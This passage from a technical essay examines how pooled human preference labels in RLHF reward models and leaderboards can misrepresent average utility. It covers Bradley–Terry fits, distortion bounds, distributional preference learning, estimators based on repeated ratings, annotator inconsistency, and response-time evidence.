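Utilities can also be scaled so that every rater's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1, with raters still choosing with probability σ(βd). The largest possible gap is then 1, so β is the log-odds that a rater picks the best conceivable response over the worst. β now sets how strong preferences can be, which the size of d did in the earlier examples. Population 3 had β = 1 and gaps of +1.946 and −10. On this scale it has β = 10 and gaps of about +0.195 and −1.

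Their main tool, the linearisation lemma, bounds a win rate by expressions that are linear in average utilities. Let U(x) be the average utility of x, let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, and let

ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

be the slope of the straight line from the point of the curve at 0 to the point at β. Then

β[ℓ U(x) − L U(y)] ≤ p(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ β[L U(x) − ℓ U(y)].

To see why, take a rater who prefers x by a gap g. The curve bends downwards for positive gaps, so σ(βg) − 1/2 is at most βLg (the tangent) and at least βℓg (the chord). The mirror image holds for raters who prefer y. Together, the two cases give the inequality for each rater. Its outer terms are linear, so averaging over raters replaces individual utilities with average ones. If the curve were straight, ℓ would equal L and the win rate would give the difference in average utility exactly.

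For a preference rate of 70 percent, the lemma gives very different guarantees depending on β:

- At β = 1, A has an average utility of at least 0.80 and B has at most 0.22. Even if everyone had the largest possible preference for A, the rate would be only 73 percent, so 70 percent leaves little room for dissent.
- At β = 5, A's average utility is at least 55 percent of B's, so B could still be the better response.
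- At β = 10, the guarantee drops to 28 percent of B's.

The lemma limits the loss, but Gölz and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable. They use their population in which only a small minority values one special item and every win rate is exactly 1/2. If β = 5 and the majority's utility for each ordinary item is 0.01, the win rates equal 1/2 when the minority makes up 2.47 percent of the population. The special item then has an average utility of 0.0247 and each ordinary item has 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. Because the win rates are all equal, a voting rule cannot identify the special item, and with many items it will nearly always choose an ordinary one.

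As the majority's utility shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches L/ℓ, which works out at

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

When each rater contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this value for large numbers of items. The Borda rule does worse, and therefore so does RLHF without a drift penalty. The last two columns below give values for the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove for the Borda rule.

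| β | Chance of picking the best over the worst | Unavoidable loss factor | Borda: at least | Borda: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 percent | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3 percent | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995 percent | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

A small β keeps all raters in the linear regime, where the loss factor is close to 1, while a large β lets raters reach the saturated regime. Nobody knows the right β for a given pool of raters. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst response over the best in 1 percent of comparisons, β is about 4.60 and the unavoidable loss factor is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

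A ratio can also exaggerate what is at stake. In the example with average utilities of 0.0247 and 0.0098, the special item is 2.5 times as good, but the difference is 1.5 percent of the utility scale. But the absolute loss can be larger. If the majority's utility for the ordinary items is 0.2 instead of 0.01, the win rates are equal when the minority is 31.9 percent of the population. The averages are then 0.319 and 0.136, so the ratio falls to 2.34 while the difference grows to 18 percent of the scale.

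Nash learning from human feedback achieves the unavoidable distortion factor exactly. It looks for a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average, instead of fitting scores. With only A and B to choose from, it picks A whenever A wins more than 50 percent of comparisons, as Bradley–Terry does, so it offers no protection against Population 3. Its advantage appears with three or more responses and grows when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct such cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, because the fitted scores are accurate for a response that dominates the comparisons but inaccurate for the responses the model can move between.

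The same bounds apply to leaderboards. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tasks, so for large β its top model could deliver only about 1/β of the average utility of another model on the list. They add that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, and that the loss has no upper limit for some unbalanced choices of pairs.

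### Counting people or adding up benefits

Some decisions call for counting each person equally. For example, a developer who wants the default behaviour that most users would choose needs the population share, which ignores intensity by design. Leaving intensity out is defensible because people's utility units may not be comparable, and because people have a reason to exaggerate their feelings if stronger feelings count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about ignoring the minority in the Pell Grant case, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

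Other decisions should maximize average benefit, so the right quantity for them is the average utility gap. For example, it is hard to defend withholding financial-aid information from students who need it just because more students find it mildly tedious. The pooled preference rate approximates the population share if all raters are in the saturated regime and tracks the average gap if all are in the linear regime, but in general it equals neither. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives implement voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

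Whether the ambiguity matters for a particular pair depends on the aim and on how strongly raters could plausibly feel. If the aim is to learn whether a majority prefers A, a rate above 75 percent guarantees that it does. A rate of 70 percent does not guarantee this, but it is good evidence if most raters clearly have settled views.

For the average gap, a guarantee requires a limit on βd. The most misleading population has a majority leaning moderately towards A and a minority that prefers B as strongly as the limit allows. Working out the highest rate such a population can produce while its average gap is zero gives these thresholds, for raters who follow Bradley–Terry with the same β:

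| Largest βd of any rater, ignoring sign | How often that rater picks the response they like less | Average gap must favour A if the rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 percent | 50.5 percent |
| 2 | 12 percent | 52.7 percent |
| 5 | 0.7 percent | 63.3 percent |
| 10 | 0.005 percent | 73.9 percent |

A 70 percent choice rate for A is enough to show that A has the higher average utility if no rater's βd exceeds about 7.7. At that strength, a rater picks the response they like less about once in 2,200 comparisons. It is hard to imagine anyone feeling that strongly about two phrasings of a weather report, so the developer can use A. But one can easily imagine it for a response that discusses abortion or suicide or reveals private information, and then the 70 percent rate does not settle which response has the higher average utility.

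A developer may also care about how benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 either way. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the even distribution (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). A developer who cares about this needs to know the distribution of utilities as well as the average.

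A developer can sometimes give different groups different responses instead of choosing one for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally large groups with opposite preferences, where each group gets a utility of 1 from its favourite response and 0 from the other. Any single response yields an average utility of 1/2, while giving each group its favourite yields 1. Their method learns from one comparison per user and the groups that the user belongs to, and it matches the unavoidable factor of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are low, which suggests that distortion can be milder with real preferences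 than in the worst case, at least for coffee. For a population like Population 2, serving the two groups separately would help far more than measuring the average gap precisely, provided the developer can tell who belongs to which group.

### What reward models do with pairs that split annotators

Strongly divided pairs are common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual annotations from two datasets previously released only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators who also said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only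 a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to taste and interpretation. They read samples of diverging pairs and found that more than 75 percent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. This counts against treating the disagreement as random inconsistency in a single rater.

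They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. They tested the models on 500 held-out examples per dataset. The reward gaps on diverging pairs resembled those on pairs with high agreement, even for models trained on every label, though ideally the gap would be small wherever people disagree. A companion model that predicted helpfulness scores showed a similar pattern. On HelpSteer2, with aggregated labels, its average reward gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie.

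Zhang and colleagues also tried using a small reward gap to detect disagreement. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair, where 0.5 is chance. The Bradley–Terry models trained on all labels scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance.

Part of this is legitimate. A pair that splits four annotators three to one counts as diverging, yet a rate of 75 percent and a margin of 1.10 would summarize it correctly. But a fully flexible model with unlimited data would give an evenly split pair a margin of zero. The trained models had to estimate the rate for unseen pairs from their text, and evidently they could not predict where people would disagree. The Borda theorem and the distortion results describe a separate failure, which persists even when the model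 has the exact preference rate for every pair.

An earlier experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows a practical consequence of pooling. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not identify which criterion applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7 percent of the time, while a model trained on both halves did so 25.1 percent of the time. The disagreement came from the instructions rather than from differences between people, but the reward model received the same kind of anonymous, conflicting labels.

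Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. These reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and they predicted which response annotators preferred about as accurately as ordinary reward models. They were trained on data that distinguished ties, slight preferences and significant ones, not just binary choices. Like ordinary reward models, language models acting as judges had trouble separating pairs on which annotators diverged from pairs on which they agreed. With a prompt from Chatbot Arena's benchmark, the judge declared a winner on 73.8 percent of the diverging MultiPref pairs and on 73.1 percent of the pairs where annotators agreed on one.

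## Testing with more comparisons: third items and repeated questions

One answer per rater about a single pair cannot distinguish the three populations. A developer can learn more while keeping the two-way choice, either by adding comparisons with a third response or by asking the same rater the same question again. Comparisons with a third response work with anonymous data, but they only test whether the Bradley–Terry model fits. Repeated questions measure how much raters differ, provided that each rater's answers are linked in the data.

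### Checking whether the log-odds add up

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so its margins have to add along a chain. For any third response C,

ln odds(A over B) = ln odds(A over C) + ln odds(C over B),

where the odds come from the pooled preference rates. The developer doesn't need to know where C stands in anyone's preferences.

Suppose every rater values C exactly halfway between A and B. A rater with gap d between A and B then has a gap of d/2 on each of the two steps, A to C and C to B. In Population 1, each step has a gap of 0.424 and a preference rate of 60.4 percent. The two margins add up to 0.847, the margin for 70 percent, so Population 1 passes.

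In Population 2 the gap on each step is +2.5 or −2.5, and raters choose their own camp's side 92.4 percent of the time. The rate for each step is

0.703 × 0.924 + 0.297 × 0.076 = 0.672,

with a margin of 0.717. Two such margins make 1.435, so the model predicts that A beats B in 81 percent of comparisons, whereas the actual rate is 70 percent. These raters already vote almost entirely with their camp at a gap of 2.5, and doubling the gap hardly moves the rate.

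| Population | Rate on each step | Predicted rate for A over B | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 60.4 percent | 70.0 percent | 70 percent |
| 2 (split and strong) | 67.2 percent | 80.8 percent | 70 percent |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 58.2 percent | 66.0 percent | 70 percent |

Population 3 departs from the model in the opposite direction. Its minority chooses B's side nearly every time even at half the gap, so doubling the gap changes only the majority's choices, and the rate rises more than the model predicts. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, this discrepancy reaches two standard errors only at about 1,500 labels per pair, compared with about 160 for Population 2.

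The check can also fail for reasons other than disagreement between raters. Raters may be more precise on some pairs than on others, for instance because they judge two similar texts more reliably than two very different ones. If the raters of Population 1 were 1.69 times as precise on the two short steps as on A against B, they would produce exactly the three rates of Population 2. Raters may also judge A against C on tone and C against B on accuracy, so no single score for C fits both comparisons. Different people may also have labelled the different pairs. The exact shape of the choice curve matters less at these rates. If all raters had the same weak preference but followed Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one, the check would predict 69.8 percent for a true rate of 70 percent.

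A developer whose data pass the check can't conclude that the raters are like those of Population 1. If C is a near copy of B, A beats C 70 percent of the time and C ties with B, so the margins add up in any population. A population in which every pair splits 50 to 50, like the one in the lower-bound argument of Gölz and colleagues, passes for every choice of C. Populations can also pass under the canonical interpretation of Sun and colleagues, in which each annotator always answers the same comparison the same way. The pooled rates satisfy Bradley–Terry for every set of responses if each annotator's biases on different responses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve for which the difference between two independent draws follows the logistic curve). The log-odds then add exactly, although all of the disagreement is between people.

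### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which uses this kind of misfit to estimate how much people disagree about each response. Their model gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score, to represent how its utility varies with hidden context, such as the rater or the instructions.

In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a variance v for each response, and the model assumes normal distributions. The probability that A wins is then

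P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(v_A + v_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices, as in Bradley–Terry training. The other version divides the utility scale into evenly spaced values and has the network output a probability for each value. To get the chance that A wins, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which A's value is higher, counting equal values as half.

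This does not help with a single pair. A 70 percent rate requires the fraction inside Φ to be 0.524, which could come from a mean difference of 0.524 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a mean difference of 5.24 with a standard deviation of 10. Populations 1, 2 and 3 would all give the same fit. Information about the variance has to come from other pairs. Suppose three responses have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the combined standard deviation is 1 for each pair. The best response beats the middle one 84 percent of the time and the worst one 98 percent. If people disagree about the best response, so that the standard deviation is 3 for pairs that include it, these rates drop to 63 and 75 percent, while the middle response still beats the worst one 84 percent of the time. A large variance moves all of a response's win rates towards 50 percent, and the model can estimate the variance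 from that pattern.

Testing the mean-and-variance model on preference rates takes more items than the three-item check. For N responses, the model has 2N − 2 adjustable quantities, since shifting all the means or rescaling everything changes no probability. There are N(N − 1)/2 preference rates, which outnumber the adjustable quantities only when there are at least five responses. In real reward-model data, most pairs have one label, so the network has to pool this evidence across texts it treats as similar.

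Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic data that mix helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels. They summarise a fitted model by

r² = variance of the mean utilities across responses / (that variance + the average variance within a response).

An r² near 1 means that the text of a response accounts for nearly all the variation in its utility. In the model, the remaining share, 1 − r², comes from hidden context.

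| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², version with evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² for the combined data, although neither had any information about which criterion applied to which label. So the method detects a large conflict between objectives. The absolute values are much less informative. For the same helpfulness labels, one version attributes 11 percent of the variation to hidden context and the other 37 percent, because they represent utilities differently. An r² from a new dataset would be hard to interpret without another dataset to compare it with.

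The estimated distributions also helped in choosing between responses. On the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the version with evenly spaced values gave the harmful answer the higher mean utility 32.1 percent of the time, compared with 25.1 percent for an ordinary reward model. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead compared responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions, the figure fell to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2 percent. For the mean-and-variance version, the same change reduced the figure from 30.5 to 20.3 percent and lowered accuracy by two points. This more cautious rule penalised harmful but helpful answers because their distributions were wide.

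These results depend on several assumptions. The most important for the three populations is that the model draws the utilities of A and B separately. In Population 2, the people who love A are the ones who dislike B, so the two utilities move in opposite directions, but the formula has no term for this. It also cannot represent raters who are generous to every response, and whose generosity cancels out when they choose. The results also assume a particular shape for the distributions, which binary data on few items cannot check. Since hidden context includes a rater's momentary error, a developer cannot tell from a large variance whether people differ from each other or each person wavers.

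In a simulation with known utilities, only responses in the top fifth of the range had utilities that depended on a hidden coin flip, and the method correctly fitted a high variance to those responses. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons cannot in general reveal the order of average utilities. This theorem applies to their own method too, and they leave open the conditions under which the method recovers the true distribution.

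### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated questions separate the two sources of variation directly. Let q = σ(βd) be a rater's individual choice probability for A. If two different raters each answer once, they agree when both pick A or both pick B. Their answers are independent and each favours A with probability p, so

agreement between two raters = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

This depends only on the preference rate, so it is 58 percent in all three populations.

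A single rater who answers twice, each time afresh, agrees with themselves with probability q² + (1 − q)². The average over raters is E[q²] + E[(1 − q)²]. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the first part is p² + Var(q) and the second is (1 − p)² + Var(q). Therefore

agreement of a rater with themselves = p² + (1 − p)² + 2 Var(q).

If all raters have the same q, the variance is zero and they agree with themselves no more often than with each other. Any self-agreement above 58 percent comes from stable differences between raters. Twice the excess equals what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement.

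| Population | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with themselves | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 58 percent | 58 percent | 49.0 percent | 42.0 percent | 9.0 percent |
| 2 (split and strong) | 58 percent | 99 percent | 69.3 percent | 1.3 percent | 29.3 percent |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 58 percent | 82 percent | 61.3 percent | 17.5 percent | 21.2 percent |

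A small study is enough to tell the three populations apart. If 100 raters each answer twice, giving 200 answers, the standard error of the agreement figure is about 5 percentage points in Population 1, 1 in Population 2 and 4 in Population 3.

Switching the sides of A and B between the two showings helps detect people who choose by position. Someone who always clicks the left response will contradict themselves every time. If the two answers are independent and depend only on the responses, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half for any q, so agreement well below 50 percent cannot come from such answers.

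### From repeated answers to the average gap

Self-agreement measures how much raters differ in their choice probabilities. A developer who wants to know which response has the higher average utility still has to convert those probabilities into utility gaps. Gölz and colleagues point out that with many answers from one person about every pair, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, and a developer could then average them over people. The extra answers help only if the method uses them. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning still face the same unavoidable loss factor when each user supplies several comparisons, because both use only the pooled win rates.

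Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeats are needed. In their model, a platform draws a user and a task at random, picks two language models, and collects n independent comparisons of them from that user on that task. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every user follows Bradley–Terry with the same known β. The aim is to rank the models by average utility, and Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

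The obvious method is to estimate each rater's gap as ln(w/(n − w))/β, where w is the number of times the rater chose A in n answers, and then average the estimates over raters. But a rater who gives the same answer every time gets an infinite estimate. Cutting estimates off at 1, the largest possible gap, introduces a bias. For a rater whose true gap is 1, the cutoff removes upward chance errors but keeps downward ones, so the estimate is too low on average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Aiyer and Shao show that the number of repeats must then grow in proportion to 1/Δ², and that recruiting more raters doesn't remove the bias.

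Their remedy replaces the logarithm with harmonic numbers. Let H_j = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, with H_0 = 0, and give each rater the score

(H_w − H_(n−w))/β.

A rater with four As in four answers gets 2.08 (taking β = 1) instead of infinity, one with three As gets 0.83, and one with two As gets 0. The score works because the log-odds have a series expansion:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = Σ [q^k − (1 − q)^k]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

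Here q^k is the probability that a rater picks A k times in a row, and (1 − q)^k is the probability that they pick B k times in a row. With n answers per rater, a developer can estimate every term up to k = n. Aiyer and Shao prove that the expected harmonic score equals the sum of the first n terms of this series, divided by β.

The first few terms explain what each extra answer contributes:

- With one answer, the series gives q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, the vote weight. Its average is 2p − 1, or 0.40 in all three populations.
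- The term for k = 2 is [q² − (1 − q)²]/2. Since q and 1 − q add up to 1, this equals (2q − 1)/2, half of the first term. It multiplies everyone's score by 1.5 and adds no information about the average gap.
- The term for k = 3 is (2q − 1)(1 − q(1 − q))/3. It gives raters with extreme choice probabilities more weight relative to their votes, and it is the first to do so.

Two answers per rater reveal the spread of choice probabilities, but improving the estimate of the average gap takes at least three. For example, a population in which 70 percent of raters have a gap of +2.57 and 30 percent have a gap of −1.62 has the same preference rate (70 percent) and self-agreement (82.5 percent) as Population 3. Its average gap is +1.32, while that of Population 3 is −0.44. With three answers per rater, 73.75 percent of raters are unanimous in both populations, but the split differs. In Population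 3, 53.6 percent answer A three times and 20.2 percent answer B three times, compared with 56.3 and 17.5 percent in the other population.

The one partial exception is a self-agreement known to be exactly 58 percent. The spread would then be zero, everyone would have q = 0.70, and the average gap would have to be 0.847. An estimate of about 58 percent is not enough, because a population in which 99 percent of raters have a gap of +0.88 and 1 percent have a gap of −100 also has a preference rate of 70 percent, with a self-agreement of 59 percent and an average gap of −0.13. The developer would have to rule out such extreme gaps on other grounds.

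Aiyer and Shao's general lower bound extends this example. A particular sequence of n answers with w As has probability q^w(1 − q)^(n−w), a polynomial of degree n in q. Data with n answers per rater therefore determine the averages of q, q² and so on up to q^n, and nothing else about the population. Because the log-odds are not a polynomial, for every n two populations exist that share these averages but have average gaps of opposite sign. The expansion behind the bound contains only odd powers, so the bound is the same for one answer as for two. The hidden gap shrinks geometrically as n grows, so in the worst case any method needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, and the harmonic score achieves that order.

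Another of their methods reduces the typical number of answers needed per rater by choosing that number at random, usually one or two and occasionally more. Since fewer raters reach the later terms of the series, the method divides each term by the probability of reaching it, which keeps the average correct. As Δ shrinks, the average number of answers per rater stays constant, but the maximum still has to grow like log(1/Δ).

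In simulations with five models and strongly divided users, Aiyer and Shao recorded the smallest number of repeats, among those they tried, at which each method would rank the models correctly given unlimited users:

| Smallest difference in average utility | Plain average of clipped estimates | Harmonic score | Random number of answers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
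| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |

Aiyer and Shao also built a population from real Chatbot Arena votes by grouping prompts into 30 clusters and fitting scores for five models in each cluster. With the actual mix of prompts, one answer per context was enough for both the harmonic score and the plain average. The plain average failed only after they reweighted the clusters to make it fail, and it then needed 96 repeats, while the harmonic score needed 4. The total number of labels can still be large when each person gives few repeats. With 32 answers per context on the reweighted population, the harmonic score found the right ranking in 60 percent of runs with 100,000 contexts, and in 99.95 percent with a million contexts, or 32 million answers.

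All these experiments set β = 1, which keeps every rater in the linear regime when utilities lie between 0 and 1. The number of answers needed per rater rises quickly when preferences can be stronger, which the order log(1/Δ) does not show. By Aiyer and Shao's formula, keeping the bias of the harmonic score safely below an average gap of 0.05 requires 23 answers per rater at β = 1, about 1,400 at β = 5 and about 300,000 at β = 10.

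The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, but the three populations have the same difficulty. The next table gives the average harmonic score each would produce with unlimited raters.

| Answers per rater | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 1.87 | 0.52 |
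| 1,000 | 0.85 | 2.03 | 0.07 |
| True average gap | 0.85 | 2.03 | −0.44 |

Ten answers per rater are enough for Population 1. For Population 3, the score has the wrong sign until each rater has answered about 1,400 times. A different score might need fewer answers, since the lower bound is well below what this score needs at large β, but asking a person the same question even a hundred times is impractical.

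### Raters who remember and raters who never waver

The formulas assume that a rater judges the pair afresh each time. A person who sees the same two responses ten minutes later may recall the first answer and repeat it. If the raters of Population 1 did this in 58 percent of the repeats, their self-agreement would rise from 58 to 82 percent and they would look like Population 3. The theory provides no way to correct for this. Aiyer and Shao assume that repeats are independent, while Gölz and colleagues allow a user's answers about the same pair to be perfectly correlated, in which case a second answer adds no information.

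Raters are less likely to remember their earlier answers if the interval is longer and they answer unrelated questions in between. But over several weeks they may also change their minds, which lowers self-agreement too. A developer can instead ask related questions, so that raters have no earlier answer to copy. If C lies halfway between A and B for everyone, the same rater can compare A with C and later C with B. In Population 2, a rater favours the same end of the scale in both answers 86 percent of the time, against 56 percent for two different raters. In Population 1, both figures are 52 percent. This test is weaker than a true repeat and depends on where C lies.

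The other limit is that repeated questions can't show which of two strong preferences is stronger. A rater with a gap of 6 picks the response they like less about once in 400 answers, and a rater with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. Over 100 independent answers, 78 percent of raters with a gap of 6 and nearly all raters with a gap of 10 would never pick it. Both groups would appear to have settled views, but the repeats wouldn't establish that one group feels more strongly. This matters in Population 3, where the sign of the average gap depends on the strength of the minority's preference. If the minority's gap were −6 instead of −10, the average would be +0.36.

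Repeated questions also measure only the product βd. Aiyer and Shao can divide by β because they assume it is known and equal for all users. If some raters are three times as careful as others, the harmonic score gives their preferences three times as much weight.

### How consistent annotators are with themselves

Preference datasets rarely include the same person answering the same question twice, so there is little direct evidence on how often people agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets. People in both datasets gave ratings from 0 to 100, so the results apply to single items, not to choices between two responses.

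In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot response ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20 percent), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, a threshold they chose because it is about one standard deviation of an annotator's shifts between ratings. In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

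They then sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no real preference behind them, and 14 as preferences the annotator had formed on the spot. In one of those 14, an annotator gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could find either balanced or evasive. Four more cases were apparent task errors, and one was a real but unsettled opinion. They judged the causes from the content, because two different ratings aren't enough to determine why someone changed their mind. All 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how often inconsistency occurs.

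In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of 281 observations and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

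These figures don't translate into a self-agreement rate for A against B, because a person who rates both responses 20 points higher in a generous mood will still pick the same one. But they are evidence against assuming that a pool's disagreement always reflects settled opinions, as it does in Population 2. Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements on preference pairs to taste and interpretation, which can be true of a dataset even if many individual answers would change on another day.

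Inconsistency was also related to how harmful people found the prompts. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale could explain some of this, because when people rate nearly everything close to 100, their ratings have less room to vary. If the relation is real, choice precision and preferences are linked, and a single β for everyone will bias the average gap. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators wouldn't solve this, because it would also change whose opinions the data represent. Background characteristics such as demographics and ideology predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance.

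High self-agreement is also ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". A pool of these two groups could produce the 99 percent self-agreement of Population 2 even if everyone would make the same choices under clearer instructions. Repeating the question cannot distinguish this case from a real conflict of preferences, but asking the annotators how they understood the criterion might.

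## Telling a weak preference from a hard judgement

Suppose one rater compares A with B many times and picks A 70 percent of the time. Repeated questions measure only the product of the choice precision β and the utility gap d. Here that product is about 0.85, so d could be 0.85 with a β of 1, or 8.5 with a β of 0.1.

Someone comparing two phrasings of a weather report might see the difference clearly and hardly care about it. If the same person compares two long medical answers, one of which gets a drug interaction wrong, they might have trouble seeing a difference that matters greatly to them.

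The two cases call for different decisions. Each wrong pick leaves the rater d units worse off, so picking wrongly 30 percent of the time means an average loss per comparison of about 0.25 units in the first case and 2.5 in the second. In the second case, paying a doctor to mark the errors in both medical answers could be worthwhile. If that help raised β from 0.1 to 1, the rater would pick A 99.98 percent of the time. The jump from 70 percent would show that the original judgement was hard, but the new rate would still not reveal d.

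The rater's margins show the relative sizes of the gaps only if β is the same for every pair. In that case, a margin of 1.7 means twice the gap of a margin of 0.85. But β is probably lower for long technical texts than for short ones, which would make this comparison invalid between them.

### Why noisy choices may not reveal the direction

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) makes a more general and more pessimistic argument. It uses a random utility model in which the rater's utility difference v varies between occasions around an average of d, and the rater picks A whenever v is positive. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which v follows a logistic distribution whose width is proportional to 1/β. Without an assumption about the shape of the noise, a choice rate of 70 percent shows only that v is positive 70 percent of the time. It doesn't determine d, which also depends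 on how far v lies from zero on each side.

For example, suppose v is between 0 and 2 on 70 percent of occasions and between −6 and 0 on the other 30 percent, with all values in each range equally likely. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B even though the rater usually picks A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that choice rates alone reveal no preference between any two options, a result they describe as well known to specialists.

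An example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues shows that lopsided noise can arise naturally. A person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units, and their appetite for risk varies from day to day. With the numbers in the example, the person takes the certain payment 60 percent of the time. The lottery still has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because the person only slightly prefers the certain payment on cautious days but much prefers the lottery on bold days.

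If the noise is symmetric around its average, a choice rate above 50 percent implies a positive average. Bradley–Terry assumes this symmetry, so a developer who trusts the model can infer the direction of the preference, and the only remaining problem is separating β from d. One can also deny that a preference is an average. Someone who favours A on 70 percent of occasions prefers A in an ordinary sense, even if they occasionally dislike it intensely. Choosing between these two definitions of preference is the same as choosing between counting people and adding up benefits, but with occasions in one person's life instead of people.

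### The response-time condition

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments that found this when people compared numbers or chose their favourite colours. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* estimated how people trade money now against money later, once from their choices and once only from how long those choices took, and the two estimates were nearly identical.

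Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore assume that response time is a decreasing function of the size of v, ignoring its sign. The developer doesn't need to know the function. Write F_A(t) for the share of A answers that the rater gives within time t, and F_B(t) for the corresponding share of B answers. The choices reveal that A has at least as high an average utility as B if

F_B(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_A(t) for every t,

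where p is here the rater's own rate of choosing A. At 70 percent the factor is 7/3, so if 30 percent of the A answers arrive within ten seconds, at most 70 percent of the B answers may do so. Put in terms of counts, the rater must have given at least as many As as Bs within any time limit.

The proof starts from the fact that a fast answer means a large momentary difference. The rater answers within time t exactly when v is further from zero than some threshold c. The condition on counts therefore says that, for every c, v exceeds c at least as often as it falls below −c. The average of v is

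E[v] = ∫ [P(v > c) − P(v < −c)] dc, from c = 0 to infinity.

If the bracket is never negative, the average can't be negative either.

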